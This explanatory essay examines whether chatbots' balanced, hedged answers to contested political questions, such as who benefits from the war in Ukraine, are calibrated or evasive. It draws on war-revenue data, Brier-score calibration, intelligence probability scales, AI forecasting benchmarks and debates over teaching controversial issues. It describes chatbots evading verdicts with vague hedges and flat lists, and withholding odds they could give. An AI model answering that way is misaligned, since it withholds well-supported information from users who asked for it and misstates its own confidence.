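# How language models answer contested political and geopolitical questions, and whether their balanced answers are calibrated or evasive

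## What "who benefits from this war?" asks

Large language models are computer programs that generate the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the questions users type concern matters on which people and governments disagree, such as where a border runs, who started a war or who gains from it. Chatbots often respond with a multi-perspective answer, which sets out several views or factors, with or without weighing them. They also hedge, which means weakening or withholding a claim with wording such as "may", "it is complex" or "some argue". Such an answer can be an accurate account of an uncertain matter or a way of not answering. Telling which it is requires first knowing what the user was asking, and then some notion of calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true).

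Take Russia's war in Ukraine, which became a full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the question "Who benefits from this war?" An answer of the familiar kind, invented as an illustration, might run:

> This is a complex question, and the answer depends on your perspective. Arms manufacturers have seen rising demand. Energy exporters such as Norway and the United States have earned more from gas, while India and China have bought Russian oil at a discount. Some argue that these interests help to prolong the war; others stress that everyone loses from a conflict on this scale.

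Nothing in the answer is plainly false. It tells users which industries earned more, though not how much. But if a user suspected that somebody wanted the war for the money, the answer only reports what "some argue" and "others stress", without saying which view is better supported. This is verdict avoidance, which means describing the sides at length without judging between them.

### The making of a chatbot

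Developers build a chatbot in stages, and any stage could contribute to an answer like this one. First, software adjusts the model's internal numbers over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The model learns language and a great many facts this way, but no settled habit of answering questions. It gets that habit from instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of requests paired with suitable responses.

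Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated judges rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second program, called the reward model, on the ratings they have and use its scores to train the chatbot. Finally, whoever deploys the chatbot can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message, which may include a rule about staying neutral on politics.

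### Five questions in one

The short question about Ukraine holds at least five longer ones:

1. Who gained measurably, in money or in something else that one can count?
2. How much of that gain would they have had anyway, without the war?
3. What is left of it after losses, and over what period?
4. Does the gain show that the party wanted the war, caused it or bears responsibility for it?
5. Was the outcome good?

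The possible meanings of the question call for different kinds of evidence. Company accounts and national statistics provide much of the evidence for who gained. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the invasion requires an estimate, because nobody can observe that alternative. Subtracting losses from gains requires deciding whose losses count and when to stop counting. Intent and responsibility depend on what people knew, decided and did, and judging the outcome good requires values as well as facts.

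### Who gained

The invented answer is right to include arms makers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) put the combined arms revenues of the world's 100 largest arms companies at a record $679 billion in 2024, the latest year with data, up 5.9 per cent from 2023. Revenues of European producers outside Russia rose faster, by 13 per cent to $151 billion, according to Evertiq's *Defence spending drives arms revenue surge* (2026), and those of the Czech ammunition supplier Czechoslovak Group nearly tripled. *Доходи світових виробників озброєнь зросли до рекордних $679 млрд*, a Ukrainian news report on the same SIPRI data, says revenues rose 23 per cent to $31.2 billion for the two Russian firms in the ranking, and 41 per cent to $3 billion for Ukraine's state arms company.

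Gas exporters gained too. The invasion made Norway Europe's largest supplier of natural gas, as the French research institute Ifri (2026) notes. Norway earned 1.5 trillion kroner (about $140 billion) from oil and gas in 2022, up from 498 billion in 2021, according to Statistics Norway estimates reported in Capital Business' *Norway earns record oil, gas revenue after Ukraine war* (2023). American exports of liquefied natural gas shifted towards Europe, which took 34 per cent of them in 2021, 69 per cent in 2022 and still 68 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025, according to *Ten years after first Sabine Pass cargo* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

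India gained from the war by buying cheaper oil. It had bought little Russian crude before the war, but became one of Russia's main customers once Western buyers withdrew and Russia offered discounts. Estimates of India's savings vary widely, even for a single year. For the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, Business Standard's *Savings for Indian refiners from Russian crude decline to a third* gives a figure of $4.9 billion. Informist quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate of around $7 billion, or 0.2 per cent of India's GDP, and the Indian rating agency ICRA estimated $7.8 billion for eleven months of the same year. CSIS's *The Geoeconomic Conundrum of India’s Oil Purchases* gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Dinakar's *US tariff impact* puts the total from January 2022 to June 2025 at about $15 billion, or a little over $4 billion a year.

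China buys more Russian fossil fuel than India does. In October 2026, China spent €10.7 billion and India €6.4 billion, both monthly records in data going back to January 2022, according to Sharma's *India’s Russian fossil fuel imports at record high of €6.4 billion*, which cites the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank. These figures show how much each country spent, not how much it saved.

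### Compared with what, and net of what

None of these numbers directly measures gains from the war, and SIPRI's are the furthest from doing so. SIPRI (2025) defines arms revenues as revenues from sales of military goods and services to military customers, so they are turnover, not profit. SIPRI's yearbook chapter *Arms production and military services* attributes the rise to heightened security concerns, ongoing conflicts and growing military budgets, not to the war in Ukraine alone. Companies would have earned some of the $679 billion even if Europe had been at peace, and SIPRI does not estimate how much.

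Estimates of Norway's gains from the war depend on the comparison used. The crudest method compares 2022 with 2021 and gives an extra trillion kroner from oil and gas together. The Norwegian finance ministry instead estimated how much more gas exports earned than they would have if prices had stayed around their five-year average from before the invasion. Its figure was nearly 1.3 trillion kroner ($111 billion) over 2022 and 2023. Halland and Mork (2024) report this estimate in *Norway is a Ukraine War profiteer* and want the money to go to Ukraine. They add that the true windfall is probably much higher, since the estimate leaves out oil.

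*Norway* (2023), a master's thesis, attributes a much lower figure to missing Russian pipeline gas: 334 billion kroner, or 27.18 per cent of Norwegian gas revenue in 2022. It uses daily data from 2016 to 2022 and a statistical model to split each movement in the European gas price among seven drivers. The model lets the drivers influence one another and uses economic theory to limit which shocks can affect which drivers immediately. The thesis then multiplies the share traced to missing Russian gas by the price and Norway's export volumes.

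The figures of 334 billion and 1.3 trillion aren't directly comparable, because the thesis covers one year and the ministry two. But even half of the ministry's figure is almost twice the thesis's, and gas was more expensive in 2022 than in 2023, so the real gap is probably larger. A comparison with old prices attributes the whole rise in gas prices above their former average to the war, whereas the thesis attributes only the effect of the Russian shortfall. The thesis also found that the price of coal mattered a great deal, so if the war helped to push up coal prices too, the thesis understates the war's effect. Neither figure is wrong, but people who say that Norway gained "because of the war" are choosing between them, usually without noticing.

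American gas exports have the same problem to a lesser degree. Large-scale exports began in 2016 and grew from 0.5 billion cubic feet a day that year to 15.0 billion in 2025. The EIA attributes the growth to abundant supply, flexible contracts and low costs as well as foreign demand. The shift towards Europe is good evidence that the war affected exports, but the growth in the total is weaker evidence because it began six years before the war.

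It is also unclear whom "the United States" refers to in such a sentence. Buyers of American liquefied gas generally pay a liquefaction fee plus a price tied to the American gas market, take ownership when the ship loads, and may send the cargo where they like. The European benchmark price averaged $32.42 per million British thermal units in the first half of 2022, according to EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026). Much of the margin at that price could therefore go to whichever trader or utility owned the cargo, American or not.

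Counting losses changes the answer further. Ukraine plainly does not benefit from the invasion, even though its state arms company raised its revenue by 41 per cent in a year. Norway's windfall came largely from European gas customers. A second Norwegian commentary, which The Kyiv Independent republished, likens the high prices to a Norwegian "war tax" on those customers. Much of the gain is therefore a transfer between Europeans rather than a gain for Europe as a whole.

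The answer depends as much on when the question is asked. According to Business Standard, the discount on Russian oil fell from $15.1 a barrel in early 2023 to between $3.5 and $4 in the spring of 2024. By March 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported, Russian crude delivered to India was selling at a record premium over the Brent benchmark. Even a large discount may not reach the buyer. In early November 2026, Russian crude sold for $31 to $33 a barrel below Brent at Russian ports but only $2.25 below it on delivery to India, according to The Insider's *Скидки на российскую нефть достигли максимума с 2023 года*. Shipping a barrel to India or China cost between $28.6 and $32.7, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. At those prices, shipping companies gained more from the discount than refineries did.

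By then "this war" had become ambiguous. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, energy prices rose again for reasons that had little to do with Ukraine. MarineLink's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026) reported that Norway's government had raised its forecast of the year's oil and gas revenue to 721.1 billion kroner because of the Iran war.

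News from the same month in late 2026 could also support either a "yes" or a "no" on whether Russia is gaining. Russia's fossil fuel exports earned €524 million a day in October 2025, the lowest since the invasion, according to the CREA data in UNN's *Russian fuel exports fell to their lowest level since the invasion*. A year later they earned €754 million a day, and CREA attributes $35.9 billion of extra seaborne export revenue over six months to the Iran war. But The Insider points out that the Russian federal budget's oil and gas income fell by 17 per cent over the first nine months of 2026.

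### From gain to intent

Lawyers have a Latin tag for the step from gain to guilt: *cui bono*, "to whose benefit?" Cicero credited it to a Roman judge, Lucius Cassius, who used to put the question in criminal trials. As a way of drawing up a list of suspects it is sensible. As proof it is weak, and a little probability theory shows why. What matters is the ratio

P(gain | the party brought the war about) / P(gain | the party did not).

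Multiplying the prior odds that the party brought about the war by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after learning that it gained. If the party would have gained whether or not it brought about the war, the ratio is close to one and the gain is almost no evidence. For example, Norway has a lot of gas to sell to Europe, so it earns more when Russian supplies fall, whoever caused the fall. A gain is stronger evidence when it depended on foreknowledge. If a hypothetical trader had bet everything on higher gas prices in the week before the invasion, there would be reason to ask what the trader knew.

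Revenue figures also can't establish intent, because they record actual gains, while intent depends on what someone expected to gain. Putin ordered the invasion, but as Halland and Mork remark, he surely did not expect a neighbour of Russia's to be the main beneficiary. On their account, the country that profited most was not the one whose leader started the war, so a table of revenues would not show who started it.

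Responsibility is wider than intent, and the dispute over Norway shows that people can fault a country for keeping its wartime gains without holding that it helped cause the war. In 2022 the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called Norway's surplus unfair and said the country should share it, but he did not blame Norway for the war (1lurer, 2022). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, rejected the label of war profiteer (Euronews, 2023). Halland and Mork still apply that label, while the commentary in The Kyiv Independent grants that Norway "did nothing to create" its captive market. Their charge is that Norway keeps the money.

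India's oil purchases raise another kind of responsibility, that of paying a state at war. How much India gains from discounted oil is a misleading guide to this responsibility, because Russia earns more from each barrel when the discount is smaller. India's payments reached a record in October 2026, even though Russian crude delivered there had not sold below Brent since August.

Revenue figures do little to settle whether the outcome was good. Two readers may both accept SIPRI's data showing a 13 per cent rise in European arms revenues, yet one may see overdue rearmament where the other sees money diverted from hospitals. They could also disagree about facts, such as whether the new weapons make an attack less likely, but some disagreement would probably remain even if they agreed on all the facts.

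### What the wording takes for granted

Someone who asks "Who benefits from this war?" assumes that somebody does, and often also suggests that the beneficiary is the reason for the war. The first assumption is safe if benefit means measured gain, since the Norwegian state and Czechoslovak Group both took in more money. It is much less safe if benefit means gain net of losses, and the right answer for some parties may be that they did not benefit at all. Someone who asks the sharper question "Who is profiting from keeping this war going?" is already accusing somebody of prolonging the war and profiting from it. A chatbot that answers with a list of names accepts that accusation, even if the list is neutral in tone.

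Whether a list is a good answer depends on what the user is asking. If the user wants to know who earned more, a list is right, because arms makers on both sides, a gas exporter and, for a time, Indian refiners all gained on some measure. Naming only the Americans or only the arms industry would be more decisive but less accurate. If the user wants to know whether any of these beneficiaries wanted the war or brought it about, the same list is evasive. The invented answer names possible culprits, adds that "some argue" they are prolonging the fighting, and gives no view on whether their gains are evidence that they wanted or caused the war. It also omits that Putin ordered the invasion.

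## What calibration means for a political question

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the claims they give probability p, a share p turns out to be true. If they call a hundred events 70 per cent likely, about seventy happen. The definition applies only to a set of claims. If someone gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance and the fighting goes on, that one case can't show whether the forecast was poor or just unlucky.

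It therefore makes little sense to ask whether one hedged answer about Ukraine is calibrated. Calibration can be measured across a chatbot's answers to several hundred political questions, but only if someone can convert the hedges into probabilities and the correct answers eventually become known. Both conditions are hard to meet, and even a perfectly calibrated chatbot could be useless.

### Calibrated and empty

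The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0.

If the answer to half of 100 yes/no questions turns out to be yes, a forecaster who always hedges by saying 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, because every forecast is 0.5 away from the outcome and 0.5² = 0.25.

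A more discerning forecaster says 80 per cent for 50 of the questions, and the event happens in 40 of them. The forecaster says 20 per cent for the other 50, and the event happens in 10. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. In each group, 40 outcomes are 0.2 from the stated probability and 10 are 0.8 from it, so the mean squared error is (40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64) / 50 = 0.16.

The two forecasters are equally calibrated, so the difference in their scores must come from something else. A standard decomposition of the Brier score identifies it. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, f their stated probability, s the share of them that came true, and b the share of all the claims that came true. Then:

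Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) × Σ n(f − s)²
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(s − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases that come true from those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
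|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0%, same two groups | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last row adds a blunt forecaster, who sorts the questions into the same two groups but claims certainty about each. This forecaster is overconfident, because a fifth of the answers are wrong, but still scores better than one who always answers 50 per cent. Someone who always claims certainty and is right in a share q of cases scores 1 − q, so the advantage disappears if worse sorting lowers q to three quarters or less.

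Giving the same hedged probability every time is calibrated only if that probability happens to match the base rate. If 90 of the 100 claims had been true, saying 50 per cent each time would still score 0.25, but 0.16 of that would come from miscalibration. A chatbot that describes every dispute as evenly balanced is uninformative, and it is also wrong if the disputes don't divide evenly.

### A list read as a forecast

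Lists have the same weakness. Suppose that, on the evidence, five parties have chances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 of being a war's largest beneficiary. Suppose a chatbot lists them without ranking them, and the reader takes this to mean that each has a 0.2 chance. Exactly one of the five is the largest beneficiary, so one in five of these claims is true. Equal chances are calibrated for any war, as long as the list includes the right answer.

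Information theory gives the cost. If the real chances are p and the reader comes away with q, the expected loss is

Σ p × log₂(p/q)

measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding out which of five equally likely parties gained most is worth 2.32 bits. With the real chances, it is worth 1.67. The difference, about 0.65 bits, is what the chatbot could have told the reader by giving the chances and did not.

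The figure assumes that people read an unranked list as equal chances, but many probably assume that the most important item comes first. If the chatbot put the parties in the right order and the reader guessed chances of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss would fall to about 0.13 bits. The loss from overconfidence can be nearly as large as the loss from the flat list. Giving the favourite 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each loses about 0.55 bits. Naming the favourite with total certainty makes the expected loss infinite, because the measure gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that could be true.

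### Words for odds

Chatbots rarely give numerical probabilities, and verbal hedges are hard to score because people read them differently. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent made this point famous in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A US estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

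A misunderstanding with worse consequences came ten years after that estimate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

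The word "may" is even vaguer than "fair chance". According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. Nobody can falsify a prediction that uses such words, and the forecaster can always reply that the event almost happened or is still to come.

US intelligence agencies deal with this by fixing what the words mean. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms:

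| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, and confidence is how well founded the analyst's estimate of that chance is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. The answer "It is complex" doesn't separate the two, since it could mean that two explanations are about equally likely or that the speaker has little evidence either way.

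ODNI also tells analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They must set out plausible alternatives and address how likely each is, but must put the main message first.

One author in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, complains that the scale asks analysts to make overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points, and says that hardly any of those assessments used it. The first complaint is overstated, since only the bands at the two ends are that narrow and "likely" covers 25 points. But the scale helps readers only if analysts use it and readers have seen it.

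### What vagueness costs

An older and more serious objection to numbers is that politics is too complicated for them. Keynes wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. Vagueness might even improve accuracy if analysts tend to be overconfident, because rounding their estimates towards the middle could correct for that.

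Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, an entrant in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers computed Brier scores for the original percentages, then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer expression, and computed the scores again. Dividing the probability scale into two bands represents phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent scales like the one in ICD 203.

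| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

The percentages are average increases in error. Rounding made every group less accurate, including the untrained forecasters, so any correction of overconfidence did not make up for the lost precision. Superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of performers each year, had the largest increases, partly because their original errors were very small. A forecast of 2 per cent for something that doesn't happen has an error of 0.0004, and rounding it to 25 per cent raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median increase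 for superforecasters under two bands was still large, at 142 per cent.

If "likely" has a fixed meaning, a chatbot can use it instead of "63 per cent" and lose little accuracy. For most forecasters, the seven probability bands of ICD 203 give nearly all the accuracy of exact percentages, which add less than 1 per cent. "Some argue" is less informative than even a two-band scale, because it doesn't indicate whether the claim is more likely true than false. A scale with only one band would make every forecast 50 per cent and every Brier score 0.25, the same score a forecaster would get by always hedging.

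The study is limited because it simulated vagueness by rounding forecasts, rather than randomly assigning forecasters to use words or numbers. The rounding is generous to vague language, since it assumes that readers interpret each phrase as the exact midpoint of its range, which Kennedy did not. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so we can learn little from the results about forecasts made several years ahead. All the questions were about the future, whereas people often ask chatbots about wars that have already begun. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to help at least as much with questions about the past and present, which should be easier to judge, but they had no data to check this.

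### Hedging that matches the model's own doubt

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can also test for faithful uncertainty, which means that the wording of a hedge matches how unsure the model itself is. They can do this without knowing the right answer.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the test of faithfulness that Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva devised in 2024. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times. If the original answer is that a man was born in 1961, and the others are "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961", none of them contradicts the claim, so the model's intrinsic confidence in it is high. If the others give 1958 and 1964, confidence is low. The experimenter then rates how decisively the original answer was worded, on a scale from 0 to 1.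 Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

This raw score is misleadingly high for models that never hedge if they are confident on most of the questions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore gave each level of confidence equal weight in the average, so that questions on which the model is uncertain count as much as those on which it is confident. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

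Simple arithmetic shows how weak that is. If a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would score about 0.5 if it never hedged. If it hedged every statement to the same middling degree, it would differ from its real confidence by a quarter of the scale on average, and so score about 0.75. Constant hedging therefore scores fairly well on this measure too, so a good score needs a further check that the hedges vary with the model's doubt.

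Rating an answer's decisiveness again raises the problem of how to interpret its wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a large set of hedging expressions that human annotators scored for confidence, and a small tool that converts a hedge into such a score. The tool needs little compute, which is useful because repeated sampling needs a lot and many commercial chatbots hide their internal probabilities. However, its scores reflect what people take a hedge to mean, which may differ from the confidence that the model's sampled answers support.

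Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee truth. If a model gives the same wrong date in all of 100 samples, it is faithful when it states that date without hedging. Repeated sampling measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong because its training text was wrong.

### What preference training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that preference training damages calibration is from 2023, which is old for this field. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared the model before and after that training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Before preference training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer differed by an average of 0.007 from the share of answers given that probability that were right. Afterwards, the average gap was 0.074.

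That is about a tenfold increase, but from a very small base, and an average error of seven percentage points is not severe. The test also used questions with an answer key and measured the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users never see. It did not measure whether the model writes "probably" in the right places, on political questions or any others. Raters' preferences for some hedges are a separate influence, and may move the wording in a different direction from the internal probabilities.

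Later work suggests that the damage is avoidable. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) further trains instruction-tuned chatbots to hedge each answer according to their own confidence in it. It reports substantial gains in faithfulness with no loss of task performance, and the method requires only the model itself and modest computing. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has the same aim but uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. If these results carry over to political questions, poor hedging results from what developers reward, which they could change.

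### When someone asks for a number

By 2026, chatbots produced good forecasts of political events when asked for probabilities, so complete ignorance of the odds does not explain why they hedge. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series, including one that records armed conflicts, and others come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

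The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and searches for current information, then has several models make forecasts and another model weigh their reasoning. A test comparing its accuracy with that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the threshold for statistical significance. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results mean that the benchmark did not detect a gap between the systems and superforecasters, but they do not prove that the two are equally accurate.

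The human side of the comparison is also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. It admits that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes this its main objection in *Not So Fast*, calling the human baseline frozen. The firm has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

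Questions taken from prediction platforms pose a subtler problem, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters with someone who just copied that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the copier, and none did reliably better after Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests. On such questions, part of a model's apparent judgment comes from the people who set the price.

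AI systems and people compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner by himself in Texas, and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup runs for only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

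In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported in December that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question in a stricter contest. The gap was well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best humans, which goes slightly beyond this evidence. "Roughly equal over a few months" is safer. Most of the leading systems are specialised and combine several models with search tools. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, by the blog's estimate. Even so, a chatbot's refusal to put odds on next month's ceasefire talks can no longer be excused on the grounds that language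 models are incapable of it.

### Questions that never resolve

All these scores compare forecasts with outcomes (f and o in the Brier score), but the questions about wars that people argue over most never have an observable outcome. Who ordered the invasion of Ukraine is a matter of record. Whether it would have happened under different Western policies is also a factual question, and someone could reasonably answer "probably". But no event will ever show whether that answer was right, so nobody can build a track record on such questions.

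Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional questions, such as "if A happens, how likely is B?" Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before its post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good answer to a conditional question may not show whether A causes B. Suppose a war is more likely to drag on when allies send more weapons. The weapons may prolong the war, or the allies may send more because they expect a long one. Blame depends on which explanation is true, but the conditional forecast is the same for both.

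One proposal is to have an AI forecast the outcomes of many combinations of circumstances, then compare the forecasts for combinations that differ only in the suspected cause. At least one company does something similar, though no study shows how well it works. To find out, the institute's researchers are turning to Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. Nobody can replay history this way, so even if a model did well at Freeciv, relying on its answers about a real war would mean extrapolating from a game.

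Calibration is even harder to apply to questions of value. A person who is 70 per cent sure that the war's outcome was unjust is not predicting that 70 per cent of such outcomes will turn out unjust, because nobody will ever be able to count them.

Repeated sampling can still be used in these cases because it doesn't require a known outcome. Suppose a model usually writes that responsibility is hard to assign, but names the same government in 95 of 100 answers when the user insists on a choice. The hedge then does not reflect uncertainty in the model. It might still be justified, for instance as a true report that people disagree, and the 95 answers might repeat a bias in the training text. Sampling can expose a mismatch between what the model usually writes and what it answers when pressed, but it cannot establish who was to blame.

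## When several views deserve a place in the answer

Listing several views can be an honest way to report that people disagree. But people disagree about nearly everything, including the shape of the Earth, and presenting the case for a flat Earth doesn't improve an answer about the Earth's shape. A chatbot therefore needs a way to decide which disagreements belong in an answer and how much they should lower its confidence.

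Philosophers of education have debated for decades which questions a teacher should present as open. They call teaching directive if the teacher means to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive if the teacher means not to. Because the distinction depends on the teacher's aim, even a class debate is directive if the teacher steers it towards a conclusion chosen in advance. A chatbot makes much the same choice when it gives a verdict or only sets out the sides, though the parallel is loose because most chatbot users are adults asking their own questions.

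### Three criteria for a controversial question

The behavioural criterion is the simplest. It counts a question as controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it, so an opinion poll is enough to apply it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, traces the criterion to Charles Bailey, who held it in 1971.

Bailey's criterion makes far too many questions controversial. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, points out that a few Holocaust deniers would be enough to make the Holocaust an open question, and asks how many people have to disagree before a matter counts as controversial. Bertucio mentions a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain, an assignment that the criterion would permit. In geopolitics,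 the criterion would also let a government accused of bombing a hospital make the matter controversial just by denying it.

The epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981 and Michael Hand defended in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), is stricter. A question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. By reason Dearden meant the knowledge, standards of evidence and methods of checking that people have developed so far. A controversy can therefore end as these develop. People once had grounds to disagree about the far side of the Moon, but on many points they no longer do.

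One of Hand's arguments is that if a teacher stays neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will conclude that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. Warnick and Smith reply that pupils need not conclude this. When a maths teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, the class understands that it is supposed to work the answer out. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts this reply. It is a good reply for classrooms but a weaker one for chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot who started a war has not asked for help working it out themselves.

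Hand also argued that a teacher who gets pupils to believe something on indecisive evidence must have used non-rational means, which is indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, although he accepts that teachers shouldn't promote such beliefs. Evidence can be strong enough to make a belief reasonable without making everyone who disagrees unreasonable, so pupils can be rationally persuaded by it. This seems the most useful point in the debate for judging chatbots. A question can be open while the evidence favours one side, so a chatbot that rightly includes several views may still need to tell the user which is best supported.

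Tillson keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where failing to believe the truth has serious consequences. He imagines a smoker who learns that smoking causes lung cancer only after he has the disease. His doctor explains that he had never asked. On this argument, withholding a well-supported verdict is worse when somebody may act on the answer. A vague answer about vaccine safety, for example, is more likely to lead to a death than a vague answer about the origins of a medieval war.

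The standard objection to the epistemic criterion is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. David Archard argued that sincere and careful people can disagree, perhaps forever, about whether a reason is good. Hand answered that careful reasoners have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public debate over abortion, euthanasia and military action. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that the sides in modern moral disputes start from premises that nobody can measure against each other. If so, declaring a moral question closed only takes a side in it. The epistemic criterion then reduces to the behavioural one, and the majority of educators, or the loudest, decide what is controversial.

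David Aldridge explains in *Reading Task*, a student guide, that in 2007 Hand applied his own criterion to three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many religious believers would dispute both his standard of defensibility and his verdict, so Bertucio's objection has real force here. It has much less on factual questions, where Bertucio grants that Dearden's idea of reason is comparatively unproblematic. Hand still holds to the criterion, and in *Revisited* (2026) he surveys the objections since 2008 and argues that one of them, which he calls the "value worry", fails.

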